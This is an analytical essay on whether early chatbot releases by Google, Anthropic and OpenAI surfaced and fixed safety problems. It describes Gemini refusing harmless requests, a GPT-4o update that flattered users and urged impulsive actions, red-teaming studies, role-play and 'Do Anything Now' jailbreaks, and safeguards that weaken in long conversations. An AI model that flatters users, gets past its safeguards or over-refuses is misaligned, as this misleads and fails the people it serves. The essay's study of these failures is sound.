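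In February an employee posted an internal message calling Bard worse than useless and asking the company not to launch it. Almost 7,000 people saw the message, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. In March the company's AI governance lead overruled a risk assessment from her own team, which had concluded that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Digital Trends adds that managers had told the ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI tools. According to HotHardware's *Google's Bard AI Slammed As A Pathological Liar And Worse Than Useless*, Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its principles.

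All of these details come from one Bloomberg investigation, which drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. People who talk to reporters about a launch are likely to be unhappy with it. But the messages were written before the launch, so they show that some staff knew about the false answers in time.

Two failures followed in 2024, after Google had renamed Bard as Gemini. In February, users found that Gemini's image generator drew racially diverse groups where this was historically inaccurate, including among Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped it from drawing people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive responsible, said engineers had tuned the model to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless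 requests.

In May 2024 Google added AI Overviews, written summaries at the top of its search results, for users across the United States. It had already offered the summaries to volunteers for about a year. Within days of the wider release, people were sharing summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Elizabeth Reid, the head of search, wrote that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread, and that nothing quite compares with having millions of people use a feature.

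### Inexperience or hurry?

Google may have stumbled because it lacked experience of real use. If so, releasing earlier would have taught it what it needed to know, and the stumble is evidence for iterative deployment. But Google may instead have stumbled because ChatGPT's release made it hurry, in which case the damage resulted from OpenAI's decision and should be counted among the harms of early release.

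The two readings imply different things about what Google knew. If inexperience was to blame, Google's testers should have missed most of the faults that embarrassed the company. If hurry was to blame, they should have found most of those faults before managers launched anyway, or been able to find them with a little more time.

Bard's false answers fit the second pattern. Google's researchers had measured the problem by January 2022, Dean joked about it that December, and employees found dangerous examples in Bard itself. Google's standard for release also changed very quickly. Dean considered the technology unready in early December, and Pichai announced Bard on 6 February. Google told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products and that, because there was so much excitement, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Engineers might also have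 improved the model a great deal in those two months, but Google didn't give the Journal that explanation.

Google launched a faulty chatbot because it was in a hurry, but a slower company might have launched a faulty one too. In an interview that Murray (2023) quotes, Pichai said that all such models gave false answers and that nobody in the field had solved the problem. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Microsoft's experience supports his claim. Microsoft's preview of the new Bing also contained factual errors, and the company had to limit the length of conversations after users reported disturbing replies. Bing used technology from OpenAI, which had been learning from outside users since 2020. If that experience were enough to prevent this kind of failure, Bing should have done noticeably better than Bard. However, Microsoft was also in a hurry, and it may not have known everything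 OpenAI's staff had learned.

The failures of 2024 are harder to blame on Google's long delay, because by then the public had been using its chatbot for almost a year. The image generator seems to have been poorly tested. Asking it for a few historical scenes would have exposed the problem, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin later said the failure was mostly due to a lack of thorough testing. The excessive refusals also fit poorly with the correction prediction, since the experts who attacked LaMDA in 2022 had reported something similar. Gemini was a different system, so this may not be the same fault, but Google had at least been warned about this type of fault.

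AI Overviews provides the best evidence for the value of release. A year of use by volunteers had not prepared Google for the questions that the general public asked, and a longer trial with similar volunteers might not have done so either. This supports the view that general release reveals faults that restricted release misses. But it doesn't show that Google would have avoided trouble in 2024 by releasing LaMDA in 2021, because it's unclear how ordinary conversations with a chatbot would have revealed that a search summary would present a joke about eating rocks as serious advice.

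On balance, hurry explains Bard better than inexperience does, while the opposite is true of AI Overviews. Neither conclusion is firm, because after November 2022 Google gained experience of real use and came under pressure from rivals at the same time. It never launched a chatbot to the general public without that pressure, so there is no calmer launch to compare with Bard's.

Internal records could separate the two readings much better. The March 2023 risk assessment would show which of Bard's faults Google knew about and how serious it thought they were, but the company has not published it. A launch plan from before ChatGPT would be even more useful. If it scheduled LaMDA's release for, say, late 2023 after a list of specific fixes, anyone could check which of those fixes Bard lacked. Pichai told staff in December 2022 that the company had "a lot" planned for the following year, but Google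 has not published such a plan. Outside Google, the ideal comparison would be a developer that held back a similar model for as long and then launched it without a rival's success to respond to. Developers that first launched a chatbot after November 2022 don't qualify, because ChatGPT was already out.

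## What did Anthropic's withholding of Claude show?

Like Google, Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out and kept it from the public until 2023. But Anthropic was a young company with no search business to protect, and it gave a different reason for waiting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he feared starting an arms race. Because Anthropic published a large test of its assistants in 2022, this case is unusually good evidence of what a developer can learn without a public release. It is much weaker evidence of whether waiting made Claude any safer.

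### What existed in 2022

Accounts of when Claude began differ by several months. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, says there was a version in Slack, a workplace messaging service, by March 2022. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version in the spring of 2022, while TIME reported that it finished training it that summer. All of these may be right, since developers retrain an assistant many times and people can disagree about which version was the first Claude.

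Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, so the delay was a year by Mann's date but only six to nine months by TIME's.

Mann's version was presumably for staff, because Anthropic didn't offer customers a Slack app until after the launch. Paid testers also talked to several assistants the company was developing at the time. A few business partners tried Claude in the last months before launch, but the general public had no access in 2022.

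### Why Anthropic waited

In its 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that it had put safety research with Claude ahead of public deployment, and that it began deploying the model once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. It also wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

Amodei gave a more dramatic account on a podcast in February 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic held back its early Claude because it worried about setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic felt free to release its own chatbot once another company had released one. He thought the delay had probably gained the world "a few months", and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

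The two accounts are compatible. A chatbot far ahead of anything on the market is more likely to alarm rivals than one that matches their products, so it makes sense for a company worried about a race to wait until the gap has narrowed. But Amodei has an interest in the matter, and he was speaking more than three years later, when he knew that ChatGPT had started a race and how much the lead in consumer AI was worth. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reported his remarks on 25 February 2026, the same week that news outlets reported that Anthropic had weakened its safety commitments. The 2023 statement deserves more weight because Anthropic wrote it before anyone knew how the race would turn out, although the company had an interest then too, because it was days from launching Claude.

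Neither account attributes the delay to a particular fault in Claude, which makes the case more useful than Google's in one respect. Google waited partly because it knew LaMDA gave false answers, so its delay was tied to the failures it expected. If Anthropic waited mostly because of how rivals might react, its delay is weaker evidence of how faulty it thought Claude was.

Anthropic chose to delay Claude, but if Amodei is right, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT ended the delay. Because Anthropic didn't choose that timing, the case is a little closer to a natural experiment. However, the release also changed the conditions Claude launched in. By March 2023, millions of people had experience with ChatGPT, and investors and rivals were paying close attention. Any difference between Claude's actual launch and an earlier one could come from those changes instead of the extra months of work.

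### What hired attackers found

Anthropic's best evidence from before the launch comes from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour so that its developer can fix the weaknesses they find. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Each tester tried to make an assistant say something bad in a short conversation. At every turn, the assistant offered two replies and the tester picked the more harmful one. At the end, the tester rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

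The researchers used many of these choices to train a separate model that scores how harmless a reply is. They then compared four kinds of assistant, each in three sizes of up to 52 billion parameters. The simplest was a plain language model given one example conversation. Another was given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. A third wrote 16 replies each time and showed the tester only the two with the best harmlessness scores. The last was trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that would score well.

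Testers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. They did about as well against the assistant given 14 good examples as against the plain one. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because their earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that such examples reduced toxic output. They thought the fixed prompts might have been less hostile than a person in conversation. Assistants that gave the safest of 16 possible replies resisted attacks best, but the researchers believed they often stayed harmless by being evasive.

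The scoring model rated larger assistants trained with reinforcement learning as harder to attack, but the testers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The assistants had been trained to get high scores from that same model, so a good score from it partly shows that the training worked as intended. The testers' ratings are subjective, but they are independent of the training.

People also found it hard to agree on what counted as a successful attack. When three reviewers rerated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with the original testers was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The number of attacks also makes the search look broader than it was, because about 50 of the testers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by reusing a template, such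 as asking for an insult that starts with a given letter.

The study supports the view that a developer can find and fix faults without a public release. Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its assistants, learned that one of its safety measures was weaker than it had thought, and used the attacks to train a better assistant. It did this before it had any customers, but the fix was partial because even the best assistants still produced some harmful replies.

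Ganguli and colleagues also reported gaps in the testing. No tester asked for a malicious program, although the models had learned from computer code as well as ordinary text. Some testers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but the researchers weren't sure that those testers knew enough to judge the answers. Anthropic's own staff found that they could get offensive replies from the assistant by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that doesn't appear among the 38,961 attacks collected.

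A few curious Anthropic employees found an easy attack by informal experiment before any public launch, which counts against the surfacing prediction. Supporters of early release could reasonably reply that hundreds of crowdworkers had missed the attack, and that users of public chatbots soon made role-play attacks famous. The crowdworkers were a poor substitute for the public in this case.

Neither group could have shown how common each kind of misuse would be. Anthropic told its testers to misbehave and gave them example topics, so the mix of attacks reflects those instructions as much as what real customers would want. This method is likely to miss surprises like the amount of medical spam OpenAI saw from GPT-3.

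### The trial with partners and the launch

Anthropic next tested Claude in a closed trial with a few businesses, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. It said the trial had run for the few months before the model's launch on 14 March 2023. This restricted release could in principle have shown how ordinary customers use a chatbot, which the red-teaming study couldn't. However, Anthropic published praise from its partners but no count of the failures they had found, so outsiders can't tell how much the trial added.

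The launch was also limited. Businesses had to request access, and Anthropic opened its own chat website to the public only in July. Anthropic let any company try Claude in Slack for free as a "virtual teammate" that could summarise conversations and answer questions (*Claude, now in Slack*).

*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of the staff who study Claude's effects on society, reports that around the launch the team relied on tests in which they tried to anticipate how people would engage with the model. Then thousands of people, and later millions, began using it in ways the team couldn't measure. This is good evidence for part of the surfacing prediction, because Anthropic hadn't learned what people would do with Claude during the months it held the model back. It also shows that release alone isn't enough, since a developer learns little from use it can't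 see. Anthropic apparently launched Claude before it could see much of how people used it.

No failure at Claude's launch became as well known as Bard's mistake about the telescope or Bing's disturbing replies. The delay alone probably doesn't explain this, because Google had also delayed, and for longer. Anthropic may have been in less of a hurry than Google, or it may have tested more thoroughly. It also had far fewer users, and reporters and investors watched it less closely than they watched Google, so the lack of scandals is only weak evidence that Claude had no faults.

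More serious misuse came later. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that people have used Claude in fraud schemes, in attempts to write malware, and in a theft of data from the Mexican government. These cases are weak evidence about the effects of the 2022 delay, since any popular and capable model will attract criminals. At most, they show that Anthropic's early caution didn't permanently prevent misuse.

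### The delay as a costly signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner instead treated the delay as evidence about Anthropic's intentions in *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023, when Toner also sat on OpenAI's board. The paper examines how governments and companies can show that they mean what they promise. Anyone can claim to care about safety, so the claim is more believable when it comes with a costly signal, a statement or action that will harm senders if they fail to follow through.

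The brief distinguishes four ways to make a signal costly. A government can tie its hands by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. A company can sink costs at the start, for example by building expensive testing facilities. It can also accept instalment costs, which it goes on paying, or reducible costs, which it pays up front but may later recover.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed Claude's delay as an instalment cost because Anthropic risked losing future revenue. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similar product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT appeared to have spurred.

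This is a sensible argument about intentions. Suppose six in ten companies with a strong commitment to safety would have held Claude back, but only two in ten of the others. An observer who began with even odds that Anthropic was strongly committed should then move to three to one. How far the odds move depends on how differently the two kinds of company would have behaved. The cost of waiting matters because an uncommitted company might also have waited if doing so had cost nothing.

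The cost is less clear than it looks in hindsight, though. Nobody in mid-2022 knew how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did. Anthropic was also a young company, and might have waited because it wasn't ready to run a public service. Few outsiders knew about the delay at the time, so it could hardly have reassured anyone until later. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* acknowledges that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

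Whether the delay prevented any failures depends on how Claude would have fared after an earlier launch, and even a perfect signal of Anthropic's intent wouldn't show that. A company that sincerely holds a model back may learn nothing useful in the meantime, and a safe release can also come by chance from a company that cares only about profit.

If anything, a more convincing signal that Anthropic was unusually careful makes the comparison between companies harder, because less of Claude's record can then be credited to the delay.

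### Did it avoid a race?

Anthropic withheld Claude to affect other companies, so its own record of failures doesn't measure whether the decision worked. Any benefit would have spilled over to the whole industry by giving rivals more time to work carefully, and comparing Anthropic with those rivals would not show it.

The delay didn't prevent a race, because one began when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it may have postponed the race. If Anthropic could have launched Claude in March 2022 and the launch had set off the same reaction, the race would have started about eight months earlier. If Claude wasn't ready until the end of that summer, the difference is three months. On these assumptions, Amodei's estimate of a few months is about right.

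The assumptions are doubtful, however. Claude came from a little-known startup and might have attracted less public attention than ChatGPT did. In that case the delay postponed very little. The gain would also be smaller, or even negative, if, as rumoured, word of Claude led OpenAI to hurry. And a few extra months are only useful if developers spend them on safety. Anthropic's red-teaming study is a partial example, although some of that testing must have come before the finished assistant, because Anthropic used the attacks to train it.

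There is also a serious argument that the delay did harm. Amodei believes Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, waiting gave less careful companies more influence over the industry. Anthropic has to take this argument seriously, though people who doubt its caution will find it much less persuasive.

### Claude 3 and the frontier

Some people took the delay as a sign of how Anthropic would behave in future. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled discussing the company's plans with Amodei in October 2022. He left believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but give outsiders only its second-best ones, and would wait for others to advance first. The investor Dustin Moskovitz reportedly had a similar impression. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying that the company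 wanted to stay near the front of the pack but not lead it.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it had beaten GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra on a range of tests. Critics accused the company of breaking a promise to stay behind the frontier. Some employees replied that this had been a priority for a while but never an explicit commitment.

The written record supports the employees. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it would be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier ones, but it didn't promise to stay behind. Still, several people got the impression that it would, at least one of them after talking to Amodei directly, so careless listening is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Either Amodei was less clear than he should have been or the company changed its mind.

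It's also unclear whether Claude 3 passed the frontier. *Claude doesn't want to die* pointed out that Anthropic had compared the new model with the launch version of GPT-4, which was nearly a year old. The latest version of GPT-4 seemed to do better than Claude 3 wherever a direct comparison was possible. However, Claude 3 did make a large advance on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, scoring 50.4% against 35.7% for the original GPT-4.

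Someone worried about a race would mainly want to know whether Claude 3 made rivals hurry. To release its next model three months earlier, OpenAI would have had to save time somewhere, and safety testing is easier to cut than the training that makes a model competitive. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this because of Claude 3. But Anthropic had cited this same danger in 2022, and by 2024 it was evidently willing to take more risk.

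### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's written commitments date from September 2023, when it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. It promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (2026), the new policy allows Anthropic to release models it considers dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. A spokeswoman told TIME that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain much traction with the federal government.

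*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the change, argues that the company has replaced firm barriers with its own judgement of whether the benefits exceed the risks. It still approves of Anthropic's honesty, since the company could have broken its commitments quietly or changed them just before a release. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was harsher. She thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do, and that Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety".

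The change limits what anyone can infer from the first delay, which Amodei called a "one-time overhang". It doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere in 2022, because a company can act sincerely and later give way to pressure. Anthropic also restricted access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview, later in 2026.

In 2022 Anthropic held Claude back until a rival had released a similar chatbot, and under the 2026 policy a rival's release can again allow Anthropic to release its own model. This rule offers little restraint in a crowded market, where the least cautious developer can set the date for everyone. If other developers follow the same rule, they will rarely hold a model back for long after a rival has released a similar one, and researchers will have few long delays to study.

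## What did OpenAI's quick release of ChatGPT show?

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 ended Google's and Anthropic's delays, and it is the usual example of releasing first and learning afterwards. OpenAI prepared the product in about two weeks, but the model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which, according to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), had finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT therefore reached the public most of a year after that training ended, about as long as Anthropic held Claude back.

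The two companies differed more in who could use their models during those months. OpenAI's customers were already using close relatives of ChatGPT through its API, while almost nobody outside Anthropic could use Claude. ChatGPT is therefore better treated as an example of what a developer learns when it moves from thousands of technically skilled users to millions of ordinary ones than as an example of release without any delay.

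### From a service for developers to a public chatbot

In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a version of its language model trained with human ratings to follow instructions. ChatGPT used the same method with added conversational data, and OpenAI put it in a free chat window. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made it. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder, said standard tests showed little difference in raw ability between the models, but ChatGPT was easier to use.

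According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team considered releasing something narrower, for meetings, writing or coding. Some members wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development, or at least for a more polished product. Facebook had just taken its Galactica bot offline after it generated false research, which was a warning to the team. Schulman and Altman pushed for an early release, and Schulman had the deciding vote.

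The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn to concentrate on specialised tools, then changed its mind in November when those tools failed to catch on among its own staff. The final sprint took ten days according to *Inside ChatGPT* in Lenny's Newsletter, or two weeks according to The Verge. The team spent much of that time trying to break the system, because nobody had yet tested it for security weaknesses.

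Senior staff still had doubts the night before ChatGPT's release. On a podcast from OpenAI (2025), research chief Mark Chen recalled that co-founder Ilya Sutskever had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Executives had earlier spent a whole meeting on whether to release it, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told CNBC in an interview summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*. Others who might have expected a say had none. Some employees in safety roles didn't even realise the launch had happened, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Former board member Shivon Zilis testified in a 2026 trial that the board had expressed extreme concern that the release went ahead without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman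 sowed 'chaos'*.

OpenAI expected a small audience for ChatGPT. The Verge reports that most guesses in an internal poll were between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and that colleagues dismissed a guess of a million as wildly optimistic. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Estimates for the first two months range from The Verge's 30 million to the 100 million in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). Even the lower estimate is 600 times the top of the range that most guesses fell in.

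OpenAI planned to learn from ChatGPT's release. Its launch post called ChatGPT the latest step in iterative deployment and asked users to report harmful answers, so the company already had that rationale at launch. But it planned for a modest preview and got one of the largest audiences of any new product. What it learned from the size of that audience was largely accidental. This makes the case slightly more useful as evidence, because OpenAI chose when to release ChatGPT but not how many people would use it.

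### Did news of Claude hasten the launch?

Some people who follow the industry suspect that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because its staff had seen or heard about Claude. If so, Anthropic's restraint did less to postpone a race than Amodei believes, because Claude prompted ChatGPT's release even without being released itself. The evidence is thin, and one person who proposed the theory in an online discussion gave it only about a 30% chance of being right.

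The published reporting supports a weaker claim, that a general fear of competitors probably played some part. A special role for Claude remains a rumour. The Verge cites a New York Times report that some of the team worried about competitors launching new chatbots first, but those competitors could equally have been Anthropic, Google or a startup. The Forbes passage about the change of mind mentions the excitement around image generators such as Stable Diffusion, but not Claude. OpenAI also didn't need Claude to give it the idea, because it had demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, to almost no interest. At most, news of Claude could help explain why OpenAI revived the project in November.

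### Which failures were new?

OpenAI already knew about many of ChatGPT's best-known failures and had listed them in the launch post, so they do little to support the prediction that release surfaces unknown problems.

| Failure | What OpenAI knew beforehand | What public use added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False answers | Listed at launch; Schulman called it the biggest concern | The settings where people relied on them, such as court filings |
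| Evading the safeguards | Listed at launch in general terms | Many specific methods |
| Political bias | Warned at launch of biased behaviour | How much people would test for it and care about it |
| Long-winded answers | Listed at launch, with a likely cause | Complaints that led to updates within weeks |
| Excessive flattery, April 2025 | Had discussed the risk; some testers felt something was off | How serious it was |
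| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | OpenAI says it learned this over time | Cases of people in crisis |
| Use for deeply personal advice | Had research on emotional reliance, but it was not a main focus | How common this use had become |

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that testing before the launch had found some unwanted outputs, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. Employees have an obvious reason to say nothing surprised them. But the first four rows don't depend on their memories, because they come from the launch post, which is dated 30 November 2022.

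A supporter of early release could object that this sets the standard too high. Knowing that a model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions", as the post put it, is very different from knowing which instructions will work. Leike similarly said that it is hard to foresee everything that will happen when a system reaches the real world. A reasonable test is whether the extra detail changed what the developer did. The methods for evading safeguards pass this test because OpenAI added them to its training and testing data. Political bias also passes. Schulman admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and thought that better choices in collecting training data could have reduced the problem.

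Release also changed OpenAI's priorities. Agarwal said ChatGPT's popularity had made known issues "bubble up and become critical". This effect on safety work is real, but it is an awkward argument for releasing early. The issues became critical partly because so many people were now exposed to them, and a company could in principle choose to fix known faults before release.

Schulman said the OpenAI team thought ChatGPT would be ready to release if it was more factual and safer than InstructGPT and other available models, and the team's limited tests suggested that it was. That standard covers only the rate of failure. If ChatGPT gave half as many harmful answers per conversation as InstructGPT, but people had twenty times as many conversations with it, it would meet the standard and still give ten times as many harmful answers in total.

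### Prompts that kept working

People soon shared jailbreaks, prompts that got ChatGPT to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI responded with adversarial training, in which one chatbot wrote attacks against another and researchers added the successful ones to ChatGPT's training data so that it would learn to resist them. The company had updated ChatGPT several times by March 2023, and Leike was optimistic that jailbreaking would become much harder, though he wasn't sure it would ever disappear.

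Jailbreaking didn't disappear. Shen and colleagues later studied jailbreaks that people had posted online. Their paper was named after "Do Anything Now", a popular type of prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. They found that some of the most effective prompts had circulated for months and still worked. OpenAI could block an individual prompt fairly quickly, but people could reword it or invent another.

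The correction prediction partly failed here. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, its own staff were describing jailbreaks as a problem they were still working on, so knowing about the fault early had not led to a fix before the successor arrived. The company can fairly reply that no developer had solved the problem and that making attacks harder has some value.

### The update that flattered its users

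In April 2025, OpenAI corrected a different fault within days. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had made it much more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users instead of being honest with them. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

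The cause was partly how OpenAI used feedback. The company trains its models on several reward signals, or scores for their answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to agree too readily.

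The company then missed the fault before launch. None of the checks that a new version had to pass tested specifically for sycophancy. The general test results looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

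| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI made a first partial fix about three days after it began releasing the GPT-4o update, and fully reversed the update after about five days. Few developers of physical products could withdraw a faulty one that quickly. The speed matters because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm done in those five days.

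Both sides of the debate can use this episode. Chen said on the podcast that only a small fraction of heavy users had flagged the problem and that most people hadn't noticed it. A large public is more likely to include the few people who will notice. On the other hand, a handful of OpenAI's own testers had noticed too, before anyone outside the company was at risk. User feedback had also helped cause the fault and then helped persuade OpenAI to launch the faulty version. More contact with users doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing, and an approval button is a bad measure of whether a conversation benefited the user.

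The reversal also restored a version that had never been shown to be free of sycophancy, since OpenAI had no deployment test for it. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points to a Rolling Stone report about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the April update made an existing pattern much worse. On this view, OpenAI undid the sudden change in five days but left the older problem in place.

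OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let poor behaviour block a launch even when a model's metrics looked good, and in some cases to offer new versions to volunteers first. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported progress on sycophancy. But users missed GPT-4o so much that the company quickly brought it back, as Heath's *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* recounts. Those users may have had good reasons for preferring GPT-4o, and the restored version was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Still, the episode shows that a developer can build a model it considers safer and then face commercial pressure to keep the old one available.

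### Harm that builds up slowly

People noticed the sycophancy quickly because a familiar product changed over a weekend. Other harms don't begin with a sudden change. A person might talk to ChatGPT every night for months while becoming more isolated, without any single answer looking alarming.

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy. It had since learned that these safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI also described a case the safeguards didn't cover. If someone who hadn't slept for two nights said they were invincible and could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and subtly encourage it.

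It isn't obvious that finding either of these faults required hundreds of millions of users. A tester can hold a long conversation, and a psychiatrist could have suggested the case of the sleepless driver. OpenAI later built a set of long, difficult conversations to test its models. The public cases seem to have shown the company that such tests were urgent. Much the same happened with the problems it knew about in 2022.

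OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October, gave the first figures on how many people might be affected. OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With the 700 million weekly users that Heath reported in August, these shares come to about 490,000 people in the first group and just over a million in each of the other two.

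These estimates don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in distress anyway, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. The estimates are also sensitive to small detection errors because the conditions are so rare. Suppose only 0.02% of users truly showed signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught all of them but also wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 other users would give an estimate of about 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledged that its system must tolerate some false alarms and that the figures could change materially.

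OpenAI reported large improvements at the same time. The table shows how much unsatisfactory responses fell on three measures. The figures for the difficult tests are calculated from OpenAI's published scores. In the mental health test, for example, satisfactory responses rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory ones fell from 73% to 8%.

| Type of conversation | Estimated fall in real use | Fall on difficult tests | Fall in clinicians' ratings |
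| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5, so the columns don't measure quite the same change. Still, the improvement looks smallest in all three rows when clinicians judge it. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI recruited them, so their judgment isn't independent either.

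The difficult tests have their own weakness, which is that they favour the replacement model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the new tests for emotional reliance and mental health around cases in which its existing models fell short. Such tests are good for checking whether a developer has fixed known faults, but they leave out any faults that only the new model has.

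The responses probably still improved, since all three measures point the same way. OpenAI dated the improved model 3 October, seven weeks after the August version it used as a baseline. The company seems to have made progress within weeks or months of making the problem a priority, but nearly three years had passed since ChatGPT's launch. In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

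Bereaved families have sued OpenAI over deaths in which they say ChatGPT played a part. A court can examine one person's messages in far more detail than statistics provide, and litigation might force the company to disclose what its staff knew and when. But a verdict in one case wouldn't show how often such harm occurs, or how many people ChatGPT directs to help.

### What could OpenAI learn only at scale?

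OpenAI has replied to critics that it could not have learned some of these lessons before release. Chen said that deliberating in a vacuum is no substitute for releasing a model, and OpenAI wrote after the April episode that real use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. The figures on distress allow a rough estimate of how much use it takes to spot such problems.

OpenAI shared its prototype of ChatGPT with about 50 friends and family members. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the chance that a group of 50 includes even one of them is

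1 − (1 − 0.0007)^50 ≈ 3.4%

So it would be unfair to expect that trial to have revealed the problem. With 5,000 testers, the chance of revealing it rises to about 97%. Estimating the share to within roughly 10% would take around 140,000 people. These figures assume that someone recognises the signs and that the testers resemble ordinary users, which friends of OpenAI employees probably didn't. But on this evidence, a restricted release to thousands or tens of thousands of ordinary people, rather than hundreds of millions, could have revealed the problem and even its approximate size.

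The better evidence for OpenAI's position is that people changed how they used ChatGPT. In May 2025 the company wrote that people had started to use it for deeply personal advice, more than they had even a year earlier. Even a very large trial in 2022 could not have shown this, because the participants would never have used anything like ChatGPT and the habits took two years to form. OpenAI had predicted in 2023 that society and AI would "co-evolve" while the stakes were relatively low, and in 2025 it used the same word to explain the turn to personal advice, which had not been one of its main concerns.

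Even the small trial contained an easily missed hint of how heavily some people might use ChatGPT. Christina Kim, a researcher on the project, told The Verge that two testers had talked to the prototype for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later saw the trial's regular users as a sign that the product might last. Both testers were company founders and may simply have been working, so it would be wrong to treat them as early cases of emotional reliance. But at any scale, people looking for a successful product will notice different things in the same data than people looking for harm.

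### How institutions adjusted

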